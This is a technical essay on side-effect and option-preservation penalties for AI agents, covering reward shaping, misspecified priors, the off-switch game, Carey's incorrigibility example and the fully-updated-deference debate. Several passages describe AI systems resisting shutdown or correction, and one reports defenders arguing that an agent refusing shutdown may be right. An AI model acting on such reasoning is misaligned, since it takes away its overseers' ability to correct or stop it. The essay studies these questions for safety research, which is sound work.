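The five gridworlds in which Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 couldn't have revealed double counting either. The best outcome in each avoids the side effect, so the agent never faces an irreversible action worth taking. To look for double counting, a designer has to raise the payment in small steps and note when the robot changes its choice. If the robot starts clearing at a payment of 8 when the owner's calculation gives 4, the penalty is too large by 4.

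### The general condition

A penalty counts the same loss twice to the extent that it covers options the agent already values because of its prior over objectives and the evidence it expects. The right penalty for an action is therefore the value the owner loses minus the part that the agent's expected value already includes. Clearing today takes away the owner's chance to wait, which is worth 5. The naive planner already includes 1 of that 5, so its penalty should be 4, while the Bayes-adaptive robot already includes all 5 and should have a penalty of 0.

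The same applies to uncertainty about objectives. The robot that gave a probability of 0.1 to losing 30 for a broken vase already expected to lose 3 by breaking it. If it would lose 4 by taking the detour, it should break the vase. Adding a penalty of 3 raises the loss it counts for breaking the vase to 6, so it takes the detour and does worse by 1 on average. If the robot's reward ignored vases, the same penalty would correctly lead it to break the vase, because 3 is less than 4.

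Uncertainty about the objective doesn't make an agent value keeping its options open unless it also expects to learn more. Suppose the robot knows that its owner may want either a building site or the wood, but doesn't expect the owner to say which. It then values waiting at 1, as the naive planner does. If the owner will in fact tell it tomorrow, a penalty of 4 is correct and doesn't count the loss twice.

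In the 2022 assistance game, by contrast, the best policy already gives weight to the agent's later options. That weight is 1/9 if the correction is expected after ten steps. Adding the derived penalty to an agent that already solves the game would double the weight to 2/9, which would be right only if the correction were expected after 5.5 steps.

Counting the loss twice changes the agent's behaviour only if the agent has to trade options against something else. Turner and colleagues prove that when the average reward is the same in every state, the best policy maximizes the agent's later ability. Doubling the weight on that ability then doesn't change what the agent does.

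### A penalty that cancels itself out

A designer can add a term for lost options to an agent's reward without any risk of double counting, though the term then protects nothing. The method comes from reward shaping, in which designers add extra rewards to help an agent learn faster. Badly chosen extra rewards can distract the agent from its real task. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping avoids this. As Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, describes it, the designer gives each state a number called its potential, Φ(s), and the agent receives this extra reward for moving from s to s′:

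F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Any policy that is optimal with these extra rewards is also optimal without them. The agent gains each potential when it enters a state and gives it back when it leaves, so over an endless future nearly everything cancels:

F(s₀, s₁) + γ · F(s₁, s₂) + γ² · F(s₂, s₃) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The total depends only on the starting state, which the agent can't change.

In the four-square room with the vase, let Φ be the average reachability of all seven states, with γ = 0.9. It is 0.85 at the start and 0.52 after the robot steps onto the vase. The extra rewards are then:

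| Robot's choice | First step | Each later step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.85 |
| Step onto the vase and stay there | −0.39 | −0.05 | −0.85 |

Breaking the vase incurs a larger penalty than keeping it intact on the first step, but a smaller one on every later step. If the robot can still save 2 by taking the short path, it will break the vase. Relative reachability does protect the vase, because it doesn't penalize staying put. The future-task reward also protects it, because the robot is rewarded for the options it still has and never has to give that reward back.

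The course notes *Reward Shaping* state the same result using the advantage function, which measures how much worse an action is than the best action in the same state. Potential-based shaping leaves every advantage unchanged. A penalty can protect an option only by changing an advantage, and any such change could count the same loss twice.

Shaping can still affect an agent while it is learning. Wiewiora studied agents that estimate the value of each action in each state and update those estimates from experience. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s). A reachability potential is therefore equivalent to starting with optimistic estimates for states that leave many options open. But it raises the estimates equally for every action in a given state, so the agent is no less likely to break the vase on its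 first choice.

### Potentials that depend on beliefs

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extend this theory to Bayes-adaptive agents in *BAMDP Shaping*. They divide the value of the agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to the agent under its original beliefs. The value of information is the change in that figure due to the evidence the agent has gathered.

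Once the robot has waited for the survey, the standing wood would be worth 1 on the original odds. A good report raises its value to 10 and a bad report lowers it to 0, so the value of information is 9 or −1. The average, 4, is the quasi-option value. If the robot has already cleared the plot, the value of information is 9 or −9, which averages zero. Before the survey arrives, the robot has no evidence, so the full value of waiting, 5, counts as value of opportunity. The prior value of the wood already includes what the robot expects to learn.

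Lidayan and colleagues also show that an agent's expected shortfall relative to a Bayes-optimal agent is the sum of its losses from acting on wrong value estimates. An extra reward can help only if it corrects such an estimate. Without the tax, a Bayes-adaptive robot has no shortfall to reduce. At B = 5, the tax raises its shortfall from 0 to 1.

Their main theorem covers potentials that depend on the agent's whole history, including what it has learned. An extra reward leaves the Bayes-optimal policy unchanged in every problem if and only if it has the potential-based form. Suppose the wood has a potential of 4 until the survey arrives, and every later situation has a potential of 0. Clearing today lowers the robot's total reward by 4, and so does waiting for the report. The robot therefore compares B − 3 with 1 and clears when B exceeds 4, as it should.

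The same potential does not correct the naive planner. At B = 2, the planner values clearing today at −1 and clearing tomorrow at −3, so it clears the wood today, as it did without the extra reward. The tax did correct it, because the tax applied only to clearing today.

In one experiment, Lidayan and colleagues compared a potential with a plain extra reward. They trained agents to choose between two levers that gave rewards with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, with ten pulls per task. Both the potential and the extra reward were based on how often the agent had pulled the first lever that gave it a reward. Training found the best strategy sooner with this count as a potential. When the count was used directly as an extra reward, the agents learned to keep pulling that lever even if its first reward had been luck, and never reached the best strategy.

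The guarantee also requires that the agent not treat the extra rewards as evidence. Suppose the robot tries to infer from its rewards whether its owner wants the wood. If it mistakes the tax for part of the owner's reward, it may conclude that the owner wants the wood. The tax would then discourage clearing both directly and by changing the robot's beliefs about what the owner wants.

If the task ends at a fixed time, the last potential may not cancel. Suppose a standing wood keeps its potential of 4 after the survey, and nothing subtracts the 4 when the job ends. Clearing the wood loses the 4 whether the robot does it today or tomorrow, but leaving it standing on unsound ground loses nothing. Waiting is then worth 3 and clearing today is worth B − 3, so the robot clears today only when B exceeds 6. This restores half of the tax's double counting. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the loss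 from leftover potential can't exceed twice the largest potential, discounted to the end of the task. That limit is 8 here, though the robot never loses more than 2.

Some researchers remove the leftover potential by adjusting the last step. Lidayan and colleagues object to this for potentials that measure knowledge, because what an agent has learned keeps its value after the episode. The same objection could apply to the wood. If the wood is worth 4 to someone after the robot's job ends, and the robot's reward leaves this out, the leftover potential corrects the omission.

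### Other people's options

The robot's reward so far includes only what its owner gains and loses. Suppose the neighbours will know by tomorrow whether the wood contains a spring they could use. There is an even chance that it does, whatever the ground is like, and the water would be worth 8 to them if the wood is still standing. A robot that waits should still clear the wood on sound ground, because clearing gains 10. On unsound ground it will leave the wood standing, so the neighbours can expect to gain 0.5 × 0.5 × 8 = 2. With the neighbours included, waiting is worth 7 and the robot should clear today only if B exceeds 6.

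At B = 5, the robot will clear when it shouldn't unless someone penalises it for the neighbours' loss. The correct penalty is 2, which doesn't count any loss twice. If a designer imposes the tax of 4 instead, half of it accounts for the neighbours' loss, which the robot had left out, and the other half is double counting.

The robot's reward also omits existence value, which has nothing to do with keeping a choice open. Because the neighbours valued the wood's survival at 3, the threshold for B rose by 1.5, so 1.5 is the right penalty for their loss. Such a penalty can be warranted even when nobody has anything left to learn. If everyone already knew the ground was unsound, the quasi-option value would be zero, but the neighbours would still lose 3 if the wood were cleared.

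| What the robot's expected value leaves out | Right charge for clearing today | Excess in a tax of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 4 |
| The neighbours' possible use of a spring | 2 | 2 |
| The wood's existence value of 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| The coming survey | 4 | 0 |

AUP and the reachability measure of Krakovna and colleagues don't capture these omissions directly, because both measure what the agent itself can do. A robot that fenced off the wood and kept the only key could still reach every state it could reach before. Relative reachability with no discount for distance would therefore give it no penalty, although its neighbours could no longer get to the spring. The opposite error is interference, in which an agent preserves its own options by taking food from someone about to eat it.

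The agent's options are therefore only a stand-in for other people's. This stand-in works well when the same event destroys both, as when a robot breaks an expensive machine that it and its designers would both have needed, but less well when people and the agent compete for the same thing.

### Charges for something other than lost options

AUP also penalizes gains in ability, to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. This isn't double counting, because greater ability never lowers a Bayes-adaptive agent's expected value. Whether an agent already has a reason to accept correction depends on what it believes about its objective and about the people correcting it. If its reward doesn't account for shutdown, its expected value doesn't include the benefit of remaining correctable, so the penalty may be needed.

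Relative reachability can also penalize the loss of options nobody values, because it gives every state the same weight, 1/|S|. Suppose the wood contains an unexploded shell and the robot can remove it permanently. If half of all possible states have the shell in place, the penalty for removing it is 0.5, which is more than the 0.43 for breaking the vase in the four-square room. The agent's expected value rightly includes no loss from removing the shell, so the penalty is an error, but it doesn't count a loss twice.

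Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant with the same problem. The agent earns reward for production and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a small amount of poison and another a larger amount of oxygen, the penalty is smaller for the poison. Changing λ doesn't help, because a high value stops production and a lower one still doesn't distinguish poison from oxygen. They add that such penalties also discourage good side effects, such as capturing carbon dioxide at no cost.

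To correct this, a designer can weight the options by how much people are likely to want them. But a designer who knows those weights could put them into the agent's prior over objectives instead. A penalty that also used them would then count the same loss twice.

### When the penalty prevents learning

If no survey is coming and the robot can learn about the ground only by clearing some of the wood, a naive planner needs a bonus instead of a penalty. At B = 2, it values clearing a tenth of the plot as a trial at 1.2, because it assumes it will go on to clear the rest based on today's odds. A Bayes-adaptive robot expects to learn from the trial, so it values the trial at 4.8 and clears the tenth without any correction. The naive planner would need a bonus of 3.6 to value the trial the same way.

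A penalty on irreversible actions may prevent this, depending on how it is calculated. If the penalty is 4 for the whole plot and proportionally smaller for part of it, the trial's penalty is 0.4. The trial is still worth 4.4, so the robot goes ahead. But some penalties reach their maximum after any irreversible action, however small. With a fixed penalty of 4, the trial is worth only 0.8, so the robot does nothing today, learns nothing and ends up with an average of 1, which is 3.8 less than it could have had.

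Penalties on unpredictability cause a similar problem. Lidayan and colleagues discuss extra rewards for states where the agent can predict what it will observe. These rewards suit environments where surprises are usually dangerous. In safe environments, they can lead an agent to stare at a wall when it should be exploring.

Penalizing gains in ability could discourage even harmless learning. Turner and colleagues defined AUP for physical states, but a designer might extend it to an agent's beliefs. Suppose the robot has to commission the survey itself, and one of its auxiliary goals is to earn as much as possible from the plot later. It could expect to earn 1 without the survey and 5 with it. AUP would penalize the difference of 4, even though commissioning a survey destroys nothing. A version that penalized only losses would leave the robot free to commission it.

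## When can a penalty make up for a wrong model or prior?

The tax of 4 was a mistake for the Bayes-adaptive robot because that robot had the right odds. Suppose half of all plots are sound, as before, but the robot believes the probability is q. It still plans correctly around the survey, so it clears today when B exceeds the loss it expects from unsound ground, 8(1 − q). Its owner would want it to clear only when B exceeds 4. The tax on clearing today that closes the gap is

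tax = 4 − 8(1 − q) = 8(q − 0.5)

If the agent assigns probability q to sound ground, the true probability is p, and the loss on unsound ground is L, then the penalty is (q − p)L.

| Robot's belief q | Clears today when B exceeds | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.4 | subsidy of 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | none |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | tax of 3.2 |
| 1 | 0 | tax of 4 |

A robot with q = 1 needs the same penalty as the naive planner, because it is certain what the survey will find and so has no reason to wait for the result. At B = 5, a robot with q = 0.2 already waits when it should clear, and a penalty would make it wait even more often.

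A penalty therefore helps only if the agent's errors tend to favour irreversible action. Suppose a designer knows that some robots have q = 0.9 and others q = 0.1, but can't tell them apart. If B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, each robot loses an average of 0.51 per plot without a tax. If the two groups are the same size, any tax adds more to the cautious robots' losses than it takes off the overconfident ones', so the best tax is zero. If three quarters of the robots are overconfident, the best tax is 1.6, which lowers the average loss from 0.51 to 0.38. The remaining loss is due to the differences between robots, because a single tax can correct only their average error.

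The penalty must also not depend on the mistake it is meant to correct. Suppose the robot has the right odds but wrongly believes that replanting would restore the wood. It clears the wood for any positive B, because it expects to undo the clearing if the survey is bad. A tax of 4 that the designer sets in advance corrects this. A relative reachability penalty doesn't correct it if the robot calculates the penalty from its own model. In that model, the robot can still reach the states with the wood standing, so the penalty is zero when there is no discount for distance.

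### Do errors lean towards irreversible action?

One possible cause of such a lean is that agents choose the actions they rate most highly. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied decision-makers who rank alternatives by imperfect estimates and take those estimates at face value. The estimate for the chosen alternative is too high on average, even if each estimate on its own is as likely to be too low as too high. In one example, three alternatives are all worth zero, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision-maker is disappointed by 0.85 on average. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction changed some of the paper's simulated figures but not its finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

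The curse biases the robot towards irreversible actions only in some problems. When the two groups of robots were the same size, those that cleared were mostly the ones that overrated clearing, but the best tax was still zero because the others lost just as much by waiting. The bias appears when many irreversible actions compete with a single way of waiting. Suppose the robot may clear one of ten plots today, and clearing any of them is really worth 1 less than waiting. If its estimates of that difference have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, each plot has a 16% chance of looking better than waiting, and the chance that at least one does is 82%. If clearing were really worth 1 more than waiting, at least one plot would almost always look better than waiting, so the robot would rarely wait by mistake.

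Smith and Winkler propose Bayesian adjustment of the estimates, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". An agent with an accurate prior lowers a surprisingly high estimate by the right amount and isn't disappointed on average. The optimizer's curse gives a fully Bayesian agent a reason for a penalty only if its prior is too generous. In the example with three worthless alternatives, an agent that expected the true values to vary as much as the errors would halve each estimate and still expect an average of 0.42 from an alternative worth nothing.

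Objectives that leave things out are a more direct cause. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and several attributes that a person values, only some of which are in the robot's objective. They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If any were higher, the robot could improve its score by diverting resources from it.

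Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. No attribute can fall below zero, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, which start at 1 each, while the other two start at 7. The sum rises from 16 to 20 as all four reach 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

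Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give the condition under which such losses have no limit. Pushing any attribute to an extreme must eventually bring the person's total utility below any fixed level, and the omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough. They see their results as a theoretical justification both for avoiding impact and for letting people revise the objective at intervals. But their model has no irreversible steps. If the designer notices that diversity has fallen and can restore it, revising the objective is enough. A penalty on lost options is more useful for things like the wood, which can't be restored by revising the objective later.

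A wrong objective can also make an agent too slow to commit. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or go on to a final one. Reaching the final goal gives a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If the stated reward gives even slight credit for the intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there, where it can average M/20 per step.

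A reward for keeping options open can cause the same error, because options are a means to later rewards. Suppose the survey has confirmed that the ground is sound, and the robot earns 1 for every day the wood stands. If it expects to earn this for more than ten days, it will never clear the plot to collect the reward of 10.

### What if the truth has no weight in the prior?

A wrong prior does little harm if experience soon corrects it. When the model is correct, a Bayesian agent's posterior normally settles on the true value as evidence accumulates. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) examines what happens to the posterior when the model is wrong.

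Suppose the robot works through many plots and learns afterwards whether each was sound. In truth 50% of plots are sound, but the robot considers only two possibilities, 70% and 90%. After 100 plots, of which 50 were sound, it is almost certain that the share is 70%. A statistician would doubt both figures, because a result this low would be very unlikely even at 70%, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the robot started with. The robot now clears whenever B exceeds 2.4, and more evidence won't change that. It needs a permanent penalty of 1.6 to raise the threshold to the correct value of 4.

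Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) prove a general version in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*. When the prior excludes the truth, the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence measures how fast, on average, the data count against a hypothesis compared with the truth.

If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior may never converge, as in an example Berk gives. Something similar can happen to the robot if it considers only shares of 30% and 70%, with equal prior weight. The odds are about 69 to 1 in favour of 70% when there are five more sound plots than unsound ones, and 69 to 1 in favour of 30% when there are five more unsound plots. The majority keeps switching between sound and unsound plots, so the robot becomes nearly certain of each figure in turn.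 The right correction switches between a tax and a subsidy, each of about 1.6, so a fixed penalty can't provide it.

Evidence about what people want is open to further errors, because the agent has to interpret behaviour. An owner who leaves a wood standing because he can't afford the machinery may look like someone who loves trees. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies methods that infer a person's reward function from their actions. It shows that nearly all the standard models of behaviour are sensitive to errors in the assumed discount factor or transition function. The result concerns a strict guarantee that the inferred reward leads to exactly the right optimal policies. Nearly correct assumptions will presumably still produce nearly correct behaviour.

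### The off-switch game

A robot that may have misjudged its objective could let a person decide whether it should act. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyzes when the robot would have a reason to do so. The robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The plan is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot wants to do what is best for the person, who knows U, but it has only a probability distribution over U.

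A rational person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two choices, is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For the plot whose owner is equally likely to want a building site or the wood, U is 10 or −8. With no extra payment for clearing today, Δ is 4, the same as the quasi-option value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their result is exactly analogous to the theorem that the expected value of information is never negative. Δ is above zero whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

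Because the gain comes from information, it falls as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability q of at least 4/9, the gain is 8(1 − q). The owner may also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that shouldn't offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. In the last column below, the owner is assumed to err equally often in both directions.

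| Robot's belief q | Gain from asking an owner who never errs | Error rate above which the robot won't ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

If the true probability is 0.5 and the owner errs 10% of the time, asking gains 3.1. A robot with q = 0.9 calculates that asking would lose 0.18, so it acts without asking. A penalty of 0.2 for acting without permission would make it ask. This small penalty recovers a large loss because the robot's choice was close, but a robot with q = 0.99 would need a penalty of 0.92.

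In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved a related result for a robot that learns from the stated choices of a person who sometimes picks the worse of two similar options. A robot with no uncertainty about the person's preferences never finds it best to defer, even if its certainty is mistaken. If communicating also reduces utility, a robot that is certain won't defer even to a perfectly rational person. In 1,000 simulated cases, robots inferred a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. Robots that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while those that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did, with little difference between the three methods used to approximate it.

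In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched that of a correct Bayesian calculation. More uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

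### A sign error

In all these cases, the robot at least understands what the person's decision means. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examined robots that don't understand this. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general type of assistance game that includes the off-switch game.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the person, who knows which it is and gives orders accordingly. In 10% of robots, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the −50 becomes a gain of 54.

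A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. Learning doesn't help, because an order to play safe is good evidence that the −50 applies, but the faulty robot counts that case as worth 54. It loses 50 in 5% of all games, an average of 2.5 per game, and its gains in the remaining games can't make up for this. A shutdown button makes no difference, because the robot ignores it for the same reason. Carey points out that a wrong prior could cause the same failure. Earlier theorems about obedient robots had assumed that the robot's posterior was correct.

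Carey's remedy is separate code that shuts the robot down on command, regardless of what the robot calculates. The person can then order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. The remedy fails if the robot can avoid situations where the shutdown button works, since a faulty robot expects to gain by doing so. Compensating the robot for shutting down isn't reliable either. In one version, even a slight benefit from avoiding the button brings the problem back.

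Carey didn't test a penalty, but one of more than 53 on the risky action would make every robot in this game choose the safe action, for an average of 1. This would stop the faulty robots, but the working ones would lose their chance to get 2. The penalty must not contain the same fault, because a sign error would turn it into a reward for taking the risk.

Carey therefore argues for a shutdown module that is small enough for programmers to verify, so that its safety doesn't depend on the whole prior and reward function being free of errors. The same reasoning favours a simple penalty, such as a fixed penalty on one known action, over AUP, which has auxiliary goals and learned value estimates and so is much harder to verify.

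### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, which is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the person's decision. If it could learn about U in other ways, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself. Critics of reward uncertainty call the general problem "fully updated deference".

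Suppose an agent thinks that people have one of two goals, each equally likely, and that nothing useful for one goal is useful for the other. If it acts on a guess, it achieves 50% of what is possible on average. If people would achieve 60% by themselves, it should let them switch it off. But if it can learn which goal is right by watching people, it expects to achieve 100%, so it has a reason to stay switched on while it learns. Once it has learned the goal, it has no more reason to defer. In the plot example, a robot that could read its owner's letters would get the 4 from the letters and gain nothing more by asking.

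This is harmless if the agent's hypotheses include the right one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives an example in which they don't. An AI is sure people want the universe filled with paperclips but doesn't know their favourite colour. Once it has asked about the colour, nothing people say can stop it.

The article also includes an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organization, MIRI, had raised the problem. Russell replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad objective only if its prior assigned zero probability to every better one. If the prior excluded the true objective but included one that gave people 99.9% of the value, he thought the result would probably be far better than people could achieve unaided. He also argued that an AI whose only objective was to keep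 observing would still have a reason to let people veto further observation, unless observing was guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain. He argued that because the AI can foresee this, it will resist shutdown even before it stops learning. He expected any learning rule that people can now state to end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the dispute seems to depend on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

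Defenders of reward uncertainty also reply that the argument has little to do with deference. If the prior gives the true objective some weight, an agent that refuses to be switched off because it can do better is probably right, and people should want it to refuse. If the prior gives the true objective no weight, the prior is at fault, and researchers should treat that as a separate problem, though defenders accept that it may be a hard one. Developers might also select systems more for effective action than for accurate beliefs.

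Many critics answer that they want agents to accept correction because they expect the prior to be wrong. Treating the wrong prior as a separate problem leaves out the case that correction was meant to handle. Reward uncertainty could still be useful while the agent has much left to learn, and some researchers hope that better models of human behaviour can keep pace with more capable agents.

The critics' answer seems right about what uncertainty can do. An agent that has learned everything it expects to learn is like the robot with q = 1, and asking is worth nothing to it. A penalty can still work at that point because it doesn't shrink as the agent becomes more confident. But it has to be larger than whatever the agent expects to gain by resisting, which could be enormous for an agent with ambitious plans.

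### Is a penalty just a prior in disguise?

For a single decision, a penalty can have the same effect as a change in the believed probability. Suppose a robot correctly believes the probability is 0.5 but has a penalty of 3.2 for clearing. It clears today only when B exceeds 7.2. A robot that has no penalty but believes the probability is 0.1 does the same.

They start to differ when evidence arrives. Suppose the robot receives a series of favourable reports on the ground before choosing. It assumes the reports are independent and that each is right 80% of the time, so each one multiplies its odds that the ground is sound by 4. The survey, which is always right, still comes tomorrow. The table shows the payment above which the robot clears today.

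| Favourable reports | Prior of 0.5, no tax | Prior of 0.1, no tax | Prior of 0.5, tax of 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 3.32 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 3.20 |

If the reports are as good as the robot thinks, the robot with the prior of 0.5 and no tax always decides correctly. After six reports, the pessimistic prior has almost no effect, so the robot that started with it also decides correctly in nearly every case. The taxed robot still waits when it should clear, and loses an average of 0.51 if B is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10.

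Suppose the seller of the plot wrote all six reports and would have made them favourable whatever the ground was like. The right threshold is still 4. The taxed robot, whose threshold is 3.20, loses only 0.03 on average, while the robot with the pessimistic prior clears for almost any payment and loses 0.79. After six favourable reports, the tax is a better choice than the pessimistic prior if the chance that the reports are worthless is above about 40%.

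A Bayesian could reply that the robot's prior should have included dishonest sellers. If a robot with the prior of 0.5 had started with a 10% probability that the reports are always favourable, its threshold would be 1.84 after six favourable reports and would rise to 3.06 after twelve, because such a long unbroken run is suspicious. A fixed tax can't adjust to evidence in this way. But the robot's designers had to think of dishonest sellers beforehand, and the tax gives some protection against errors they didn't think of.

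A false prior also affects decisions that the designer never meant to change. Suppose there is no payment for clearing today, and the survey costs 2. Buying the survey is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to the owner, while clearing without it is worth 1. A robot with the right odds buys the survey, even with a tax on clearing today. A robot that puts the probability of sound ground at 0.1 values the survey at only 1 before its cost, so it doesn't buy it and never clears the plot.

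*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares strong priors with outright prohibitions. Its agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and following a rule, such as never sharing a certain document. The agent counts how often people have rewarded each choice, estimates from this how often they reward completing the task, and completes it with that probability. A designer can strengthen the prior for the rule by adding imaginary observations in its favour to the count. The more the designer adds, the less real experience changes the agent's behaviour. A prohibition is the limit as the number of imaginary observations goes to infinity.

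| Starting point | Expected violations if the rule is right | Misleading rewards needed to overturn the rule | Chance of survival if the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 imaginary observation | 4.52 | 100 | 92% |
| 100 imaginary observations | 0.87 | 199 | 31% |
| 10,000 imaginary observations | 0.014 | 10,099 | 0.1% |
| 99% belief that the rule has no exceptions | 0.010 | 100 | 4% |
| Prohibition | 0 | never overturned | 0.1% |

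The violations are for one copy of the agent over 139 encounters. People first reward the rule for 100 encounters, and the misleading rewards come from later training that rewards only the task. The rule counts as overturned when the agent breaks it at least half the time. In the last column, people reward the task in 5% of encounters, and 100 copies of the agent have to last for 139 encounters.

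Being 99% sure that the rule has no exceptions prevents violations about as well as 10,000 imaginary observations, as long as the evidence is sound. But this belief gives almost no protection against misleading training, because a single rewarded exception refutes it. The prohibition is the only starting point that no training can overturn. If the rule is wrong, however, the prohibition and the 10,000 observations are about equally disastrous.

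The survival figures depend on the harsh assumption that a copy disappears if it makes the unrewarded choice. If every copy follows the rule even once when people reward the task, none are left. When Brennan and colleagues relaxed this assumption, always following the rule could be the best policy even if people occasionally rewarded the task. They recommend strong priors or prohibitions where designers are confident in the rule and violations are harmful, and they recommend learning where human judgements are uncertain or may change.

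Like a prohibition, an option-preservation penalty resists misleading evidence, but a large enough reward can outweigh it. Brennan and colleagues find this weakness in agents that give the task and the rule fixed weights. As the value of the task rises, such an agent becomes almost certain to break the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. Suppose the robot that is certain the ground is sound misreads a payment of 3 as 30. The tax of 4 that made up for its wrong belief doesn't stop it from clearing. A ban on clearing before the survey would stop it, but if the payment really were 9, the same ban would cost the owner 5.

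## Would a better prior, a pessimistic rule or asking for help work instead?

An option-preservation penalty offsets the effect of an agent's mistake without correcting the mistake. Designers could instead give the agent better beliefs about its objective, have it plan for worse outcomes than it expects, or make it ask someone before it acts. These methods rely on different knowledge, and some would make a correct Bayesian agent too cautious, as a penalty does.

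### Treating the reward as evidence

The robot crossing the room breaks the vase because it takes its reward literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what its designer wants. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind, and it may mean little in others. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

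P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · U)

U is the true reward the robot would collect on average in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to get a distribution over true rewards. This takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every other reward the designer could have written.

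The designer of the robot that gave a probability of 0.1 to losing 30 for a broken vase could have included a penalty for breakages in the reward, but didn't. If the training room had no vase in it, the robot would have behaved the same with or without the penalty, so the designer's choice is no evidence about whether broken vases matter. The robot keeps its probability of 0.1 and still takes the detour. But if a vase had stood on the shortest path in training, a designer who cared about vases would probably have penalized breaking them. With β = 0.1, the robot's probability then falls to about 0.01, so it takes the short path. Relative reachability would give the same penalty in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how the designer chose the reward.

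The experiment used a grid called Lavaland. The designer trained a robot on maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass, with a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. In the simpler versions, the robot could recognize lava but had no reliable reward for it. In the harder versions, lava appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern across 50 measurements. Robots that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, and robots that used inverse reward design did so less often. All the robots did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could recognize only dirt, grass and targets, because it could mistake lava for a target.

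The inference alone would not have kept the robot off the lava. As with the vase, a robot that maximizes expected reward drives straight across lava if it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample possible reward functions from its beliefs and choose the path whose lowest score across the sample was highest.

This choice is reasonable for a robot that will learn nothing more about lava. A robot that expected an answer tomorrow could include that answer in its plan instead, and the paper predicts that asking the designer questions will be an important next step.

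Planning for the worst reward also brings back the problem of choosing a baseline. Adding a constant to every path's value under one candidate reward doesn't change which path a robot that maximizes the average chooses, but it can change which reward is worst. A robot that plans for the worst therefore has to measure each path against a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot tends to stay where it is when it is very uncertain. In a preliminary comparison, the average behaviour from training worked best as the baseline, perhaps because the test maps resembled the training maps.

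The robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The prior must also include something close to the true reward. In the experiments, rewards were weighted sums of features. If the features had been the red, green and blue values of each square, perhaps no weighted sum would have been close to the true reward.

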